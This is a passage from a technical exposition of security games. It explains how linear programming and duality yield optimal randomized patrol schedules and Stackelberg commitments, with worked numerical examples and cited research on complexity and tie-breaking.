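Return to the three schedules, and suppose an attack costs the defender 26 at target 1 and 20 at targets 2 and 3, less 5 for each unit of coverage. The old mixture is no longer the best:

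| | Loss with no coverage | Coverage at (0.4, 0.6, 0) | Loss | Coverage at (0.6, 0.4, 0) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 26 | 1.6 | 18 | 2.4 | 14 |
| **Target 2** | 20 | 1.6 | 12 | 1.4 | 13 |
| **Target 3** | 20 | 1.8 | 11 | 1.2 | 14 |

Moving a fifth of the force from *s*₂ to *s*₁ cuts the worst loss from 18 to 14. Moving more would raise the loss at target 3 above 14. Targets 1 and 3 now limit the defender, instead of 1 and 2, because moving weight to *s*₁ takes three times as much coverage from target 3 as from target 2. The defender still has no reason to use *s*₃, whatever the targets are worth, because it gives every target less coverage than the old mixture does.

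The optimal weight on *s*₁ rises with the loss at target 1, but more slowly once that loss passes 22.5. When the losses at all targets start at 20, each extra unit of loss at target 1 initially adds 0.04 to the weight. Above 22.5, target 3 replaces target 2 as the second limiting target, and each extra unit adds only 1/35, or about 0.029. At a loss of 40, all the weight is on *s*₁ and target 3 has no coverage. The defender's expected loss at target 1 is then 20 even with the heaviest coverage available, the same as at the unguarded target 3.

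If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, this mixture is also the defender's best commitment. Xu gives metro fare inspection as a natural example, since the operator collects the fine that the evader pays. In other games, the attacker may not choose the target that hurts the defender most. The mixture still guarantees the defender a payoff of at least *h*, but another commitment may do better.

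### How many schedules the best mixture needs

There is always a best mixture that uses at most |*U*| schedules. The program for the required force shows why. It has one constraint for each target in *U*, and a linear program with that many constraints has an optimal corner at which no more than |*U*| variables are positive. The count includes any surplus coverage, since each target's surplus is a variable too. The number of schedules in use plus the number of targets in *U* with more coverage than they need is therefore at most |*U*|. In the three-target example, two schedules and one surplus, at target 3, make three. (If *M*(*U*) = 0, any single schedule is optimal.)

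Even when *U* contains every target, the bound is one lower than the *T* + 1 schedules that an arbitrary coverage vector may require. An arbitrary vector can lie inside the attainable set, but if *M*(*U*) is positive, the maximin vector lies on the set's boundary, where one fewer schedule is enough. For the city with over a million routes, 40 routes are enough. The bound cannot be lowered in general, because a single guard who can stand at any one of *T* targets has to visit all of them to give each a coverage of 1/*T*.

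The bound also holds for targets of unequal value. The program then has |*U*| + 1 constraints, so a corner has places for at most |*U*| + 1 nonzero variables. The variable *h* takes one of these places, which again leaves |*U*| for schedules and surpluses.

There can be more than one optimal mixture. Suppose the air marshal has tours (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and *U* contains only flight 2. Both tours include that flight, so every mixture gives it a coverage of 1 and is optimal. But the coverage of flight 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the mixture. Averaging two different optimal mixtures gives another optimal mixture, so there is either exactly one or infinitely many.

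A defender with several optimal mixtures can choose among them with a second linear program, which keeps the coverage of *U* at *M*(*U*) or above and maximizes a second objective. If the marshal also wants to protect flights 1 and 3 as evenly as possible, the solution is to fly each tour half the time. Without a second objective, the mixture depends on the algorithm. The simplex method stops at a corner of the optimal set and so returns a mixture of few schedules. An interior-point method tends towards the middle of the set and may spread the weight over many schedules, which could suit a defender who worries about attackers watching in real time.

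### How long the program takes to solve

The classical guarantees for linear programming are called weakly polynomial because they depend on the length of the input numbers. As Huiberts explains, longer numbers slow Khachiyan's algorithm, the ellipsoid method, because each arithmetic operation takes more work and the method is allowed more operations. If a patrol planner wrote the payoffs to ten decimal places instead of two, the method could therefore take more steps, in addition to more work per step.

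A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids the second problem. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, define it by two conditions. The number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons must be bounded by a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains. The lengths of the numbers it computes must also be polynomial in the length of the input. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the search for such an algorithm in a 1998 list of great problems for the next century.

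Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, noted that nobody knew whether linear programs, and therefore the security game problems in their paper, had a strongly polynomial algorithm. Dadush and colleagues still called this an outstanding open question on 20 October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm, released on 24 November, settled it, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, counts the result among the major recent advances in the field. The number of arithmetic operations needed to solve the maximin program can now be bounded in terms of the number of schedules and the number of targets alone.

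Dadush and colleagues describe a 1986 algorithm by Éva Tardos whose number of steps depends on the numbers in the constraint matrix but not on those in the objective or on the right-hand side. The algorithm is strongly polynomial if the matrix entries are small whole numbers. When each schedule either protects a target or doesn't, as with the air marshals, the matrix of the maximin program contains only 0, 1 and −1, so Tardos's algorithm already solves the program in strongly polynomial time. The new result matters more when the coverage figures, or the amounts by which coverage reduces losses, have many digits.

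According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng largely explained in 2001 why the simplex method is usually fast despite its exponential worst case. They showed that adding a little randomness to the problem makes the running time polynomial, although their bound included a term raised to the power of 30. Huiberts thinks the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture matters little in practice, since its smallest counterexample has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Practical simplex codes shift the constraints slightly as they run, and Huiberts and collaborators have proved that a simplex method that does this takes polynomial time.

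Interior-point methods have the best general running times. At each step they solve a system of linear equations, which in theory takes about as long as multiplying two matrices of the same size. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports a new method from OpenAI that multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with *n*³ for the schoolbook method. This speedup is of little use to a defender with 40 targets, because the equations can be reduced to a system of about 41, however many schedules there are.

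A maximin program is large because it has one column for each schedule. Programs with many more columns than rows are easier to solve than their size suggests. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) cites an algorithm that solves such programs in nearly linear time, so doubling the number of schedules roughly doubles the running time. Song and colleagues timed their equilibrium algorithm, which solves the maximin program repeatedly, using the commercial solver Gurobi on a desktop computer. On random schedules with whole-number coverage from 0 to 10, the running time also rose in proportion to the number of schedules, and it did not depend on how many targets each schedule covered.

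Song and colleagues had not expected growth this slow from a linear program. They suggest that their test problems may have been small for a modern solver, or that Gurobi exploited some structure in them. Linear growth helps only while the list of schedules is manageably short. Adding one more layer of four neighbourhoods to the city multiplies the number of routes by four, and the solver's work grows at least as fast.

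## The attacker's side: the dual program

The schedules *s*₁ = (4, 1, 0), *s*₂ = (0, 2, 3) and *s*₃ = (1, 1, 1), mixed with weights (0.4, 0.6, 0), give every target a coverage of at least 1.6. To prove that no mixture does better, suppose an attacker picks target 1 with probability 0.2 and target 2 with probability 0.8. The average coverage at the attacked target is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 under *s*₁, 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 under *s*₂, and 1 under *s*₃. A mixture gives a weighted average of these three values, so it can't exceed 1.6. But a mixture that gave every target more than 1.6 would also average more than 1.6 against this attacker, so no such mixture exists.

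Other attack probabilities give other ceilings. If the attacker picks each target a third of the time, *s*₁ and *s*₂ both average 5/3, which proves only that the maximin coverage is at most 5/3. A second linear program, called the dual of the maximin program, finds the lowest ceiling. The maximin program is called the primal.

### Deriving the dual

The maximin program maximizes *h* subject to *h* ≤ Σ_z *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) for every target *j* in *U*. Multiply each of these constraints by a number *y*(*j*) ≥ 0 and add them up:

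*h* Σ_j *y*(*j*) ≤ Σ_z *x*(*z*) [ Σ_j *y*(*j*) *s*_z(*j*) ].

If the multipliers add up to one, the left side is just *h*, and the multipliers form an attack distribution, meaning a probability for each target in *U*. The expression in square brackets is the coverage that schedule *z* collects under *y*, which is the average coverage at the attacked target when the whole force is on *z*. If no schedule collects more than *r*, the right side is at most *r*, because the weights *x* also add up to one. So *h* ≤ *r*, and the best bound of this kind comes from the dual program:

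minimize *r*, subject to

- Σ_j *y*(*j*) *s*_z(*j*) ≤ *r* for every schedule *z*,
- Σ_j *y*(*j*) = 1, and *y*(*j*) ≥ 0 for every target *j* in *U*.

The dual has a variable for each target and a constraint for each schedule, the reverse of the primal.

The multipliers can't be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. If the defender required exactly equal coverage, the constraints would be equations and the multipliers could have either sign. In the example, the multipliers (−1, 5, −3) add up to 1 and give each of the three schedules a weighted coverage of exactly 1. This proves that equal coverage can't exceed 1, although no attacker could use −1 and −3 as probabilities.

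### Duality and the minimax theorem

Weak duality is the fact that no feasible *h* exceeds any feasible *r*. The proof takes two lines:

*h* = Σ_j *y*(*j*) *h* ≤ Σ_j *y*(*j*) Σ_z *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*)

= Σ_z *x*(*z*) Σ_j *y*(*j*) *s*_z(*j*) ≤ Σ_z *x*(*z*) *r* = *r*.

The first line holds because every target in *U* has coverage of at least *h*, and the second because no schedule collects more than *r*.

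By strong duality, the highest *h* equals the lowest *r*. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) explains that this holds whenever both programs have feasible solutions. If *U* contains a target, the maximin program has a feasible solution, and any attack distribution is feasible for the dual when *r* is set to the largest amount that a schedule collects against it. The optimal value of the dual is therefore also *M*(*U*).

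This equality is a case of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem concerns zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose the defender picks a schedule, the attacker picks a target in *U*, and the defender's payoff is the coverage at that target. The theorem then states that

max_x min_y Σ_z Σ_j *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) *y*(*j*) = min_y max_x Σ_z Σ_j *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) *y*(*j*).

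On the left, the defender commits to a mixture and the attacker responds. On the right, the attacker commits to a distribution and the defender responds. Holzman (2023) explains in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* that the theorem is significant because knowing the opponent's strategy is normally an advantage, but this advantage disappears when both players can randomize.

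In the three-schedule example, a defender who has to announce a single schedule does best with *s*₃, which guarantees a coverage of 1. An attacker who has to announce a single target does best with target 2, where the defender can achieve a coverage of at most 2. Without randomization, moving second therefore improves either side's result by one unit of coverage. If both sides randomize optimally, the expected coverage is 1.6 regardless of who moves first.

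The theorem needs some restriction on the strategies, and having finitely many is enough. Holzman's standard counterexample is a game in which each player names a positive integer and the larger number wins. A player who knows the other's probabilities can name a number high enough to win almost every time, so moving second still gives a decisive advantage.

Von Stengel recounts that in October 1947 George Dantzig explained his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with an "eye-popping" lecture on duality. Von Neumann suspected that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. The minimax theorem follows easily from duality, and the coverage program needs only this direction. The converse was harder to prove. Dantzig's 1951 proof turned any linear program into a game, but in one case the game's solution gives no information about the program. Dantzig acknowledged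 the gap, and according to *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023), Adler filled it several decades later.

### Complementary slackness

At the optimum *h* = *r*, so both inequalities in the weak duality proof become equalities. The average coverage under *y* therefore equals the minimum, so every target that *y* might attack has exactly the minimum coverage. Likewise, the defender's schedules collect *r* on average, which is the most that any schedule can collect, so every schedule in use collects exactly *r* and is a best response to *y*. These two conditions are called complementary slackness.

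In the example, target 3 has coverage 1.8 and is never attacked under *y*, while *s*₃ collects only 1 and has no weight. Anyone who knows the best mixture can use this pattern to solve the dual by hand. Target 3's coverage is above the minimum, so *y*(3) = 0. Both *s*₁ and *s*₂ are in use, so they collect the same amount, which means 4*y*(1) + *y*(2) = 2*y*(2). Target 2 is therefore four times as likely to be attacked as target 1, which gives *y* = (0.2, 0.8, 0).

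These odds are optimal even though targets 1 and 2 have the same coverage, because any other odds would give the defender a better reply. If the attacker chose between the two targets with a fair coin, for example, *s*₁ would yield 2.5. An attacker who has seen the defender's mixture loses nothing by striking target 1 every time, so the optimal *y* does not predict where an attack will come.

A schedule's shortfall under *y* also limits what a mixture that includes it can guarantee. Under *y*, *s*₃ collects 0.6 less than the other two schedules, so a mixture with weight *x*(3) on it can guarantee at most 1.6 − 0.6*x*(3). A defender who sends a tenth of the force out on *s*₃, perhaps for training, can still guarantee 1.54.

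The converse of complementary slackness can fail, because a target with no attack probability need not have surplus coverage. In a small game from von Stengel, whose rows can be read as the schedules (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), the defender's best mixture uses each schedule half the time and gives all three targets a coverage of 1. Always attacking target 1 is an optimal *y*, although targets 2 and 3 have no surplus. Attacking all three equally often is also optimal. There is always some pair of optimal solutions in which every target with no attack probability has surplus coverage, but a solver may return a different pair.

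### Checking a proposed mixture

By weak duality, *x* and *y* are both optimal if the lowest coverage in *U* under *x* equals the largest amount that any schedule collects under *y*. Checking this takes only multiplication and addition, so a defender doesn't have to trust the solver that produced the mixture. Most solvers return *y* along with *x*.

A defender strategy and an attack distribution still bound the error when they are not both optimal. Splitting the force equally between *s*₁ and *s*₂ guarantees 1.5, and the uniform attack distribution gives an upper bound of 5/3 on what any strategy can guarantee. The equal split is therefore within 1/6 of the best possible.

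The method also works for targets of unequal value. If the defender loses 26 instead of 20 when target 1 is attacked unprotected, the mixture (0.6, 0.4, 0) keeps the worst expected loss to 14. No mixture can do better, because against the attack distribution (3/7, 0, 4/7) the defender loses 14 on average with *s*₁ or *s*₂ and about 17.6 with *s*₃.

The optimal *y* also shows where extra protection would help. Suppose the defender in the original example can post a permanent guard who adds 0.1 to the coverage of one target. A guard at target 2 raises the maximin coverage by 0.08, a guard at target 1 raises it by 0.02, and a guard at target 3 doesn't raise it at all. Each gain is 0.1 times the target's attack probability. These rates hold only for small additions. At target 2, the gain slows once the extra coverage passes 1/7, because target 3 then becomes a weak point too.

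A new schedule can help only if it collects more than *r* under *y*. The schedule (3, 1, 3) provides more coverage in total than any of the original three, but it collects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so adding it to the list would leave the maximin coverage at 1.6. (Methods for very long lists use this test to decide which schedules to generate.)

### Fractional covers

When each schedule either protects a target fully or misses it, a fractional cover is a set of non-negative weights on the schedules that gives every target in *U* a total coverage of at least 1. The fractional covering number is the smallest total weight of a fractional cover.

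This number is the force needed to guarantee one unit of coverage, so *M*(*U*) is its reciprocal. Loeb and West (2016), in *Fractional and Circular Separation Dimension of Graphs*, use the same relationship to turn a range of covering problems into games.

Suppose there are three targets and the schedules are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Each target is in two schedules, so giving every schedule weight ½ puts a total weight of 1 on each target. This is a fractional cover of weight 1.5. Dividing the weights by 1.5 gives a mixture that runs each schedule with probability 1/3 and covers each target with probability 2/3. If the attacker strikes each target with probability 1/3, every schedule covers the attacked target with probability 2/3. Therefore no mixture can guarantee coverage above 2/3, and no fractional cover can have weight below 1.5.

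Covering every target with whole schedules takes two pairs, since one pair always misses a target. Using each of these two pairs half the time would guarantee a coverage of only 1/2. Loeb and West's definition of fractional covering allows repeats, which reduces the number of patrols needed per cover. Over three days, the defender can run each of the three pairs once and cover every target twice, an average of 1.5 patrols per cover.

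The attacker also has a whole-number problem, which is to find the largest set of targets in which no two are on the same schedule. If this set has *I* targets, an attacker who picks one of them uniformly at random faces coverage of at most 1/*I*. If *C* schedules together cover every target, the defender can guarantee coverage of at least 1/*C*. The maximin coverage therefore lies between 1/*C* and 1/*I*.

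Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki (2017), in *Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks*, apply these bounds to a patroller who walks around a network. An attack on a node takes two time steps, and the patroller stops it by being there during either step. The patrol has to repeat after a fixed number of steps. If that number is even, the patroller can do no better than to choose a link at random, with the right probabilities, and walk back and forth along it. Each link is then a schedule that covers its two ends. The pairs above form the first network in this table:

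| Network | Most nodes with no two linked | Fractional covering number | Fewest links that cover every node | Chance of stopping an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Triangle** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2/3 |
| **Five-node example** | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2/5 |
| **Line of seven nodes** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1/4 |

The five-node network contains a triangle and a separate link between the other two nodes, along with some links that the best patrol doesn't use. The patroller picks the separate link with probability 2/5 and each side of the triangle with probability 1/5, while the attacker picks each node with probability 1/5. On the line, whole links do as well as fractional ones. Alpern and colleagues note that the same holds for every bipartite network, one whose nodes form two groups with links only between the groups.

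A defender who wants to run only a few different patrols, perhaps because crews have to train for each one, has to choose whole schedules. A set of *k* schedules can give every target some coverage only if the schedules cover all the targets between them. Deciding whether such a set exists is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Each schedule is either in or out, so there are 2^*S* possible selections, and averaging two of them doesn't produce another selection. The average of two mixtures is always another mixture, and a linear program can use this property. The dual can prove that a mixture is optimal, but for whole schedules it gives only a lower bound on the number needed, such as 1.5 when the answer is 2.

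Even a good approximation can be hard to find. A greedy method repeatedly adds the schedule that covers the most uncovered targets. For *n* targets, it uses at most about ln *n* times as many schedules as necessary. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proves that guaranteeing a factor of (1 − ε) ln *n* is NP-hard for every ε > 0, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better factor than the greedy method unless P = NP. Earlier results were weaker. One in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021) rules out only factors below ¼ log *n* and requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

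These are worst-case results, and real instances are often easier. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) studies how to place detectors in pipeline networks. It solves set cover for the defender and the corresponding integer program for the attacker to bound the share of attacks detected. Both problems are NP-hard, but modern integer programming software could solve them on large benchmark networks.

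### When the payoffs are not exact opposites

In the four-payoff model, the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss, so a defender might have to choose among three kinds of strategy. A minimax strategy minimizes the attacker's best payoff, and a maximin strategy maximizes the defender's own worst payoff. A Nash strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, where both sides choose at the same time and neither can gain by changing its choice alone. In a zero-sum game, these three kinds of strategy are the same.

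Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's Nash and minimax strategies are the same even when the game is not zero-sum. They make only the usual assumption that coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and the result holds with or without the subset rule.

The proof compares the game with a zero-sum version in which the attacker's payoffs stay the same and the defender's become their negatives. Let *b*(*j*) be the defender's gain when target *j* goes from uncovered to covered in the original game, and *d*(*j*) the attacker's loss. For each attack distribution *y* in the original game, define a rescaled distribution *q* for the zero-sum version:

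*q*(*j*) = λ *y*(*j*) *b*(*j*) / *d*(*j*),

where λ > 0 makes the probabilities add up to one. If the defender changes its coverage from *u* to *v*, its payoff in the original game changes by

Σ_j *y*(*j*) *b*(*j*) [*v*(*j*) − *u*(*j*)].

In the zero-sum version, against *q*, the payoff changes by

Σ_j *q*(*j*) *d*(*j*) [*v*(*j*) − *u*(*j*)] = λ Σ_j *y*(*j*) *b*(*j*) [*v*(*j*) − *u*(*j*)].

The two changes have the same sign, so a defender strategy is a best response to *y* in one game exactly when it is a best response to *q* in the other. The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, and *y* and *q* put positive probability on the same targets, so *y* is a best response exactly when *q* is. So every equilibrium of one game matches an equilibrium of the other with the same defender strategy. In the zero-sum version, the defender's Nash strategies are the defender's minimax strategies,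 which depend only on the attacker's payoffs, and those did not change.

The same correspondence shows that equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that the defender's strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. The attacker's payoff is the same in all equilibria, but the defender's can vary. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets in which the defender's only Nash strategy is to guard target 1 all the time. In one equilibrium, the attacker always strikes target 1 and the defender gets 1. In another, the attacker strikes target 2 a third of the time and the defender gets 2/3.

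Maximin strategies are another matter. In Korzhyk and colleagues' game with one guard and three targets, the attacker gets 1 from an uncovered target and 0 from a covered one. The defender gets nothing if the attacked target is uncovered, and 1, 2 or 3 if it is covered, depending on the target:

| | Payoff if covered | Minimax coverage | Defender's expected payoff | Maximin coverage | Defender's expected payoff |
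|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6/11 | 6/11 |
| **Target 2** | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/11 | 6/11 |
| **Target 3** | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/11 | 6/11 |

The maximin strategy raises the defender's guaranteed payoff from 1/3 to 6/11, but it leaves target 3 so exposed that the attacker's best payoff rises from 2/3 to 9/11. This strategy makes sense for a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs. If the assumed attacker payoffs are correct, it can't be part of an equilibrium, because the attacker would always strike target 3 and the defender would then want to move the guard there.

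In the zero-sum version of this game, the attacker strikes each target with probability 1/3. Undoing the rescaling gives attack probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 in the original game. The attacker has to strike target 1 most often because catching an attack there is worth least to the defender, who would otherwise stop guarding it.

The coverage program computes the minimax strategy here because all targets are equally attractive to the attacker, so raising the lowest coverage lowers the attacker's best payoff. When some targets are more attractive than others, the program can miss the minimax strategy. In the example with one guard and two targets, where the attacker gained more from an unguarded B than an unguarded A, the minimax strategy guards B with probability 0.6, but the coverage program guards each target with probability 0.5. To find the minimax strategy, a linear program has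 to minimize an upper bound on the attacker's expected payoff at every target. Maximizing a lower bound on the defender's expected payoff gives the maximin strategy instead.

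## One defender: a linear program for each target the attacker might choose

In the four-payoff model, the defender's payoff depends on where the attack falls, and the attacker chooses a target only after seeing the mixture. A tiny change in the mixture can send the attack somewhere else and change the defender's payoff abruptly. This happens in the game from Korzhyk and colleagues with one guard and the schedules {1, 2} and {3, 4}, whose full payoffs are:

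| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| **Target 2** | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Targets 3 and 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose clearance applies and the guard goes to {1, 2} with probability *p*. The attacker then expects 5 − 3*p* from target 1, 4 − *p* from target 2 and *p* from target 3 or 4, so the attacker switches from target 1 to target 2 at *p* = ½. The defender's payoff rises from 9 to 9.5 as *p* goes from 0 to ½. It drops to about −2.5 just past ½, then rises to −2 at *p* = 1.

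The extra variable *h* used to maximize the lowest coverage doesn't work here, because it handles a minimum and the attacker doesn't necessarily choose the target where the defender's payoff is lowest.

### Guessing the target first

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard method in 2006. The defender provisionally assumes that the attacker will strike some target *k*, the candidate target, and looks for the best mixture that makes this assumption true. With *k* fixed, everything is linear. As before, the defender's expected payoff from an attack on target *j* is *a*(*j*) + *b*(*j*) *v*(*j*). Write the attacker's as *g*(*j*) − *d*(*j*) *v*(*j*), where *g*(*j*) is the payoff from an unguarded target and *d*(*j*) > 0 is what full coverage takes away. The program for candidate *k* is to

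maximize *a*(*k*) + *b*(*k*) *v*(*k*), subject to

- *g*(*j*) − *d*(*j*) *v*(*j*) ≤ *g*(*k*) − *d*(*k*) *v*(*k*) for every other target *j*,
- *v*(*j*) = Σ_z *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) for every target *j*,
- Σ_z *x*(*z*) = 1, and *x*(*z*) ≥ 0 for every schedule *z*.

The first line makes *k* a best response for the attacker. The defender solves one such program for each of the *T* targets and keeps the mixture with the highest payoff. With several guards, each entry in the list must again be a complete deployment.

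The best of the *T* answers gives an optimal commitment. Take any optimal commitment, and let *k* be the target the attacker then strikes. The commitment satisfies the constraints of program *k*, so the best of the *T* answers is at least as good. Conversely, suppose the defender commits to the mixture from any one of the programs. That program's candidate target is among the attacker's best responses, and the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so the defender gets at least the payoff the program computed. No answer can therefore exceed the optimal commitment's payoff.

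Letting the attacker randomize among tied targets makes no difference, because the defender would then get an average of the payoffs at those targets, which can't exceed the best of them.

Some of the programs may have no solution, but at least one always does, because the attacker has a best response to every mixture. Kroer (2022) points out in *Lecture Note 16* that the method therefore also proves that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium always exists.

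Once we substitute for *v*, each program has *S* variables and, apart from the sign conditions, *T* constraints, which makes it about as large as the maximin program for all the targets. With 40 targets and a million schedules, the defender solves 40 programs, each with a million variables and 40 constraints. A corner solution has at most *T* positive weights, so there is always a best commitment that uses at most *T* schedules.

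For the game above, the four programs have only one free number, *p*, and we can solve them by hand:

| Candidate | Values of *p* that make it a best response | Defender's payoff there | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | *p* ≤ ½ | 9 + *p* | 9.5 |
| **Target 2** | *p* ≥ ½ | −3 + *p* | −2 |
| **Target 3** | none (it would need *p* ≥ 2) | | infeasible |
| **Target 4** | none (it would need *p* ≥ 2) | | infeasible |

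The best commitment is *p* = ½, for a payoff of 9.5. A minimax strategy instead minimizes the attacker's best payoff, which falls to its lowest value, 3, at *p* = 1. The guard then goes to {1, 2} every day, the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2. Maximizing the defender's own worst payoff leads to the same mixture. The defender does 11.5 worse here than with the best commitment, and in general the difference has no upper limit. If the defender lost thousands from an attack on target 2, the minimax strategy would still lead the attacker there.

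(Maximizing the lowest coverage over all four targets does give *p* = ½, but only by accident. If the attacker's payoff from an unguarded target 1 were 5.5 instead of 5, the best commitment would move to *p* = 0.6, while the coverage program, which takes no account of payoffs, would stay at ½.)

### How the subset rule closes the gap

Under the subset rule, the best commitment in this game is to guard target 2 every day and target 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker then expects 3 from either target, which is the minimax value, so the best commitment is now a minimax strategy.

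Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this always happens under the subset rule if the attacker strikes a single target. Let *r* be the lowest value to which any mixture can limit the attacker's best payoff, and suppose that some optimal commitment leaves the attacker with more than *r*. Let *B* be the set of the attacker's best responses to that commitment.

1. Under a minimax strategy, every target in *B* is worth at most *r* to the attacker. That is less than under the supposed optimum, so every target in *B* has more coverage than before.
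2. Starting from the minimax strategy, the defender trims the coverage of each target in *B* until it is worth slightly more than *r*, but still less than under the supposed optimum. The subset rule allows this.
3. Every target outside *B* is still worth at most *r*, so the attacker's best responses are again exactly the targets in *B*.
4. Each of them has more coverage than under the supposed optimum, so the defender's payoff is higher wherever in *B* the attack falls. The supposed optimum was therefore not optimal.

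Clearance blocks the second step. In the four-target game, trimming target 1 would also trim target 2.

Because the defender's minimax and Nash strategies coincide, the best commitment is then also safe against an attacker who doesn't watch the patrols. The converse of the theorem is false, because a minimax strategy may not be the best commitment. For example, guarding both target 1 and target 2 every day is a minimax strategy, since the attacker's best payoff is still 3. But the attacker now strictly prefers target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2 again. A defender who computes a minimax strategy therefore still has to reduce its excess coverage to get the best commitment.

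With the trimming, one linear program is enough. The defender first minimizes *r* subject to *g*(*j*) − *d*(*j*) *v*(*j*) ≤ *r* for every target, then cuts coverage to exactly (*g*(*j*) − *r*) / *d*(*j*) wherever *g*(*j*) exceeds *r*, and to zero elsewhere. Every target with *g*(*j*) ≥ *r* is then tied for the attacker, who strikes the one that is best for the defender. No commitment can do better, because by the theorem an optimal one holds the attacker to *r*, so it must give the attacked target exactly the trimmed coverage. In the example, *r* = 3 and the trimmed coverage is (2/3, 1, 0, 0), so the attacker strikes the target where the defender gets 9 + 2/3 rather than −2.

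Without the subset rule, the defender must again solve *T* programs, though a gap like the one in the four-target game seems to be unusual. In Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments on games that break the rule, the best commitment was almost always a Nash strategy.

### Can the defender count on the tie?

At *p* = ½, targets 1 and 2 are both worth 3.5 to the attacker, and the payoff of 9.5 is for an attack on target 1. If we instead make the cautious assumption that the attacker picks whichever tied target is worst for the defender, a best commitment may not exist.

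Kroer shows this with an inspection game. An inspection costs the inspector 1 if the other player is honest. Cheating costs the inspector 10 if there is no inspection and 6 if there is. The other player gets 0 for honesty, 1 for undetected cheating and −9 for getting caught. If the inspector inspects with probability *q*, cheating is worth 1 − 10*q*, so any *q* above 0.1 deters it. A lower *q* is cheaper, but at exactly 0.1 the cautious assumption brings the cheating back, and there is no smallest number above 0.1. If ties favour the inspector, the answer is simply *q* = 0.1, at an expected cost of 0.1. (If neither player can commit, the inspector loses 2 on average.)

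Kiekintveld and colleagues defend the favourable assumption by arguing that a slight change of mixture can often break the tie, as it did for targets A and B. In the four-target game, setting *p* = 0.499 breaks the tie and lowers the defender's expected payoff by 0.001.

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, object that the word "often" hides real failures when schedules tie targets together. In one of their examples, a single guard has the schedules {1, 2, 3} and {4}:

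| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Target 2** | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| **Target 3** | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| **Target 4** | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

If the defender plays the first schedule with probability *p*, the attacker expects 1 − 2*p*, 2 − 4*p*, 3 − 6*p* and 12*p* − 8 from targets 1 to 4 respectively. At *p* = ½ the first three are all worth 0 and target 4 is worth −2. Target 2 is a best response only at this point, where it gives the defender 50. The other three programs have much lower values, so the method returns *p* = ½ with a value of 50. But the attacker strictly prefers target 3 if *p* is slightly lower and target 1 if it is slightly higher, and in both cases the defender gets roughly 0.

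Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some mixture makes it the attacker's only best response. To test target *k*, a linear program maximizes *u* subject to target *k* being worth at least *u* more to the attacker than every other target. The target is inducible exactly when the largest *u* is positive. For target 2, the comparison with target 1 requires *u* ≤ 1 − 2*p*, and the comparison with target 3 requires *u* ≤ 2*p* − 1. These two bounds add up to zero, so *u* can't be positive and target 2 is not inducible.

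If *k* is inducible, some mixture of schedules makes it the attacker's only best response. When the planned mixture leaves *k* tied with other targets as a best response, the defender can break the tie in favour of *k* by blending in a little of the first mixture, and can make the resulting loss in expected payoff arbitrarily small.

The remedy is to run the programs as before but ignore the answers for targets that fail the test. The result is an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which always exists and takes at most 2*T* linear programs to find. If two targets have the same attacker payoffs and the same schedules, the attacker can never strictly prefer one to the other, so Guo and colleagues treat them as a single target and assume that the attacker hits the one that is worse for the defender. In the example, the defender plays *p* just above 9/14. The attacker then strictly prefers target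 4, and the defender gets about 8.79, which is much less than 50 but achievable.

The subset rule removes the problem if the attacked target has some coverage, because the defender can then reduce that coverage slightly without changing the coverage of the other targets.

Guo and colleagues generated random games with 400 to 800 targets, three or five guards and 18 to 30 schedules. Depending on the setting, the usual method overestimated what the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of the games, and in 4% to 14% another mixture had a better guarantee than the one the method found. They warn that these overestimates could mislead an agency deciding how many guards to hire.

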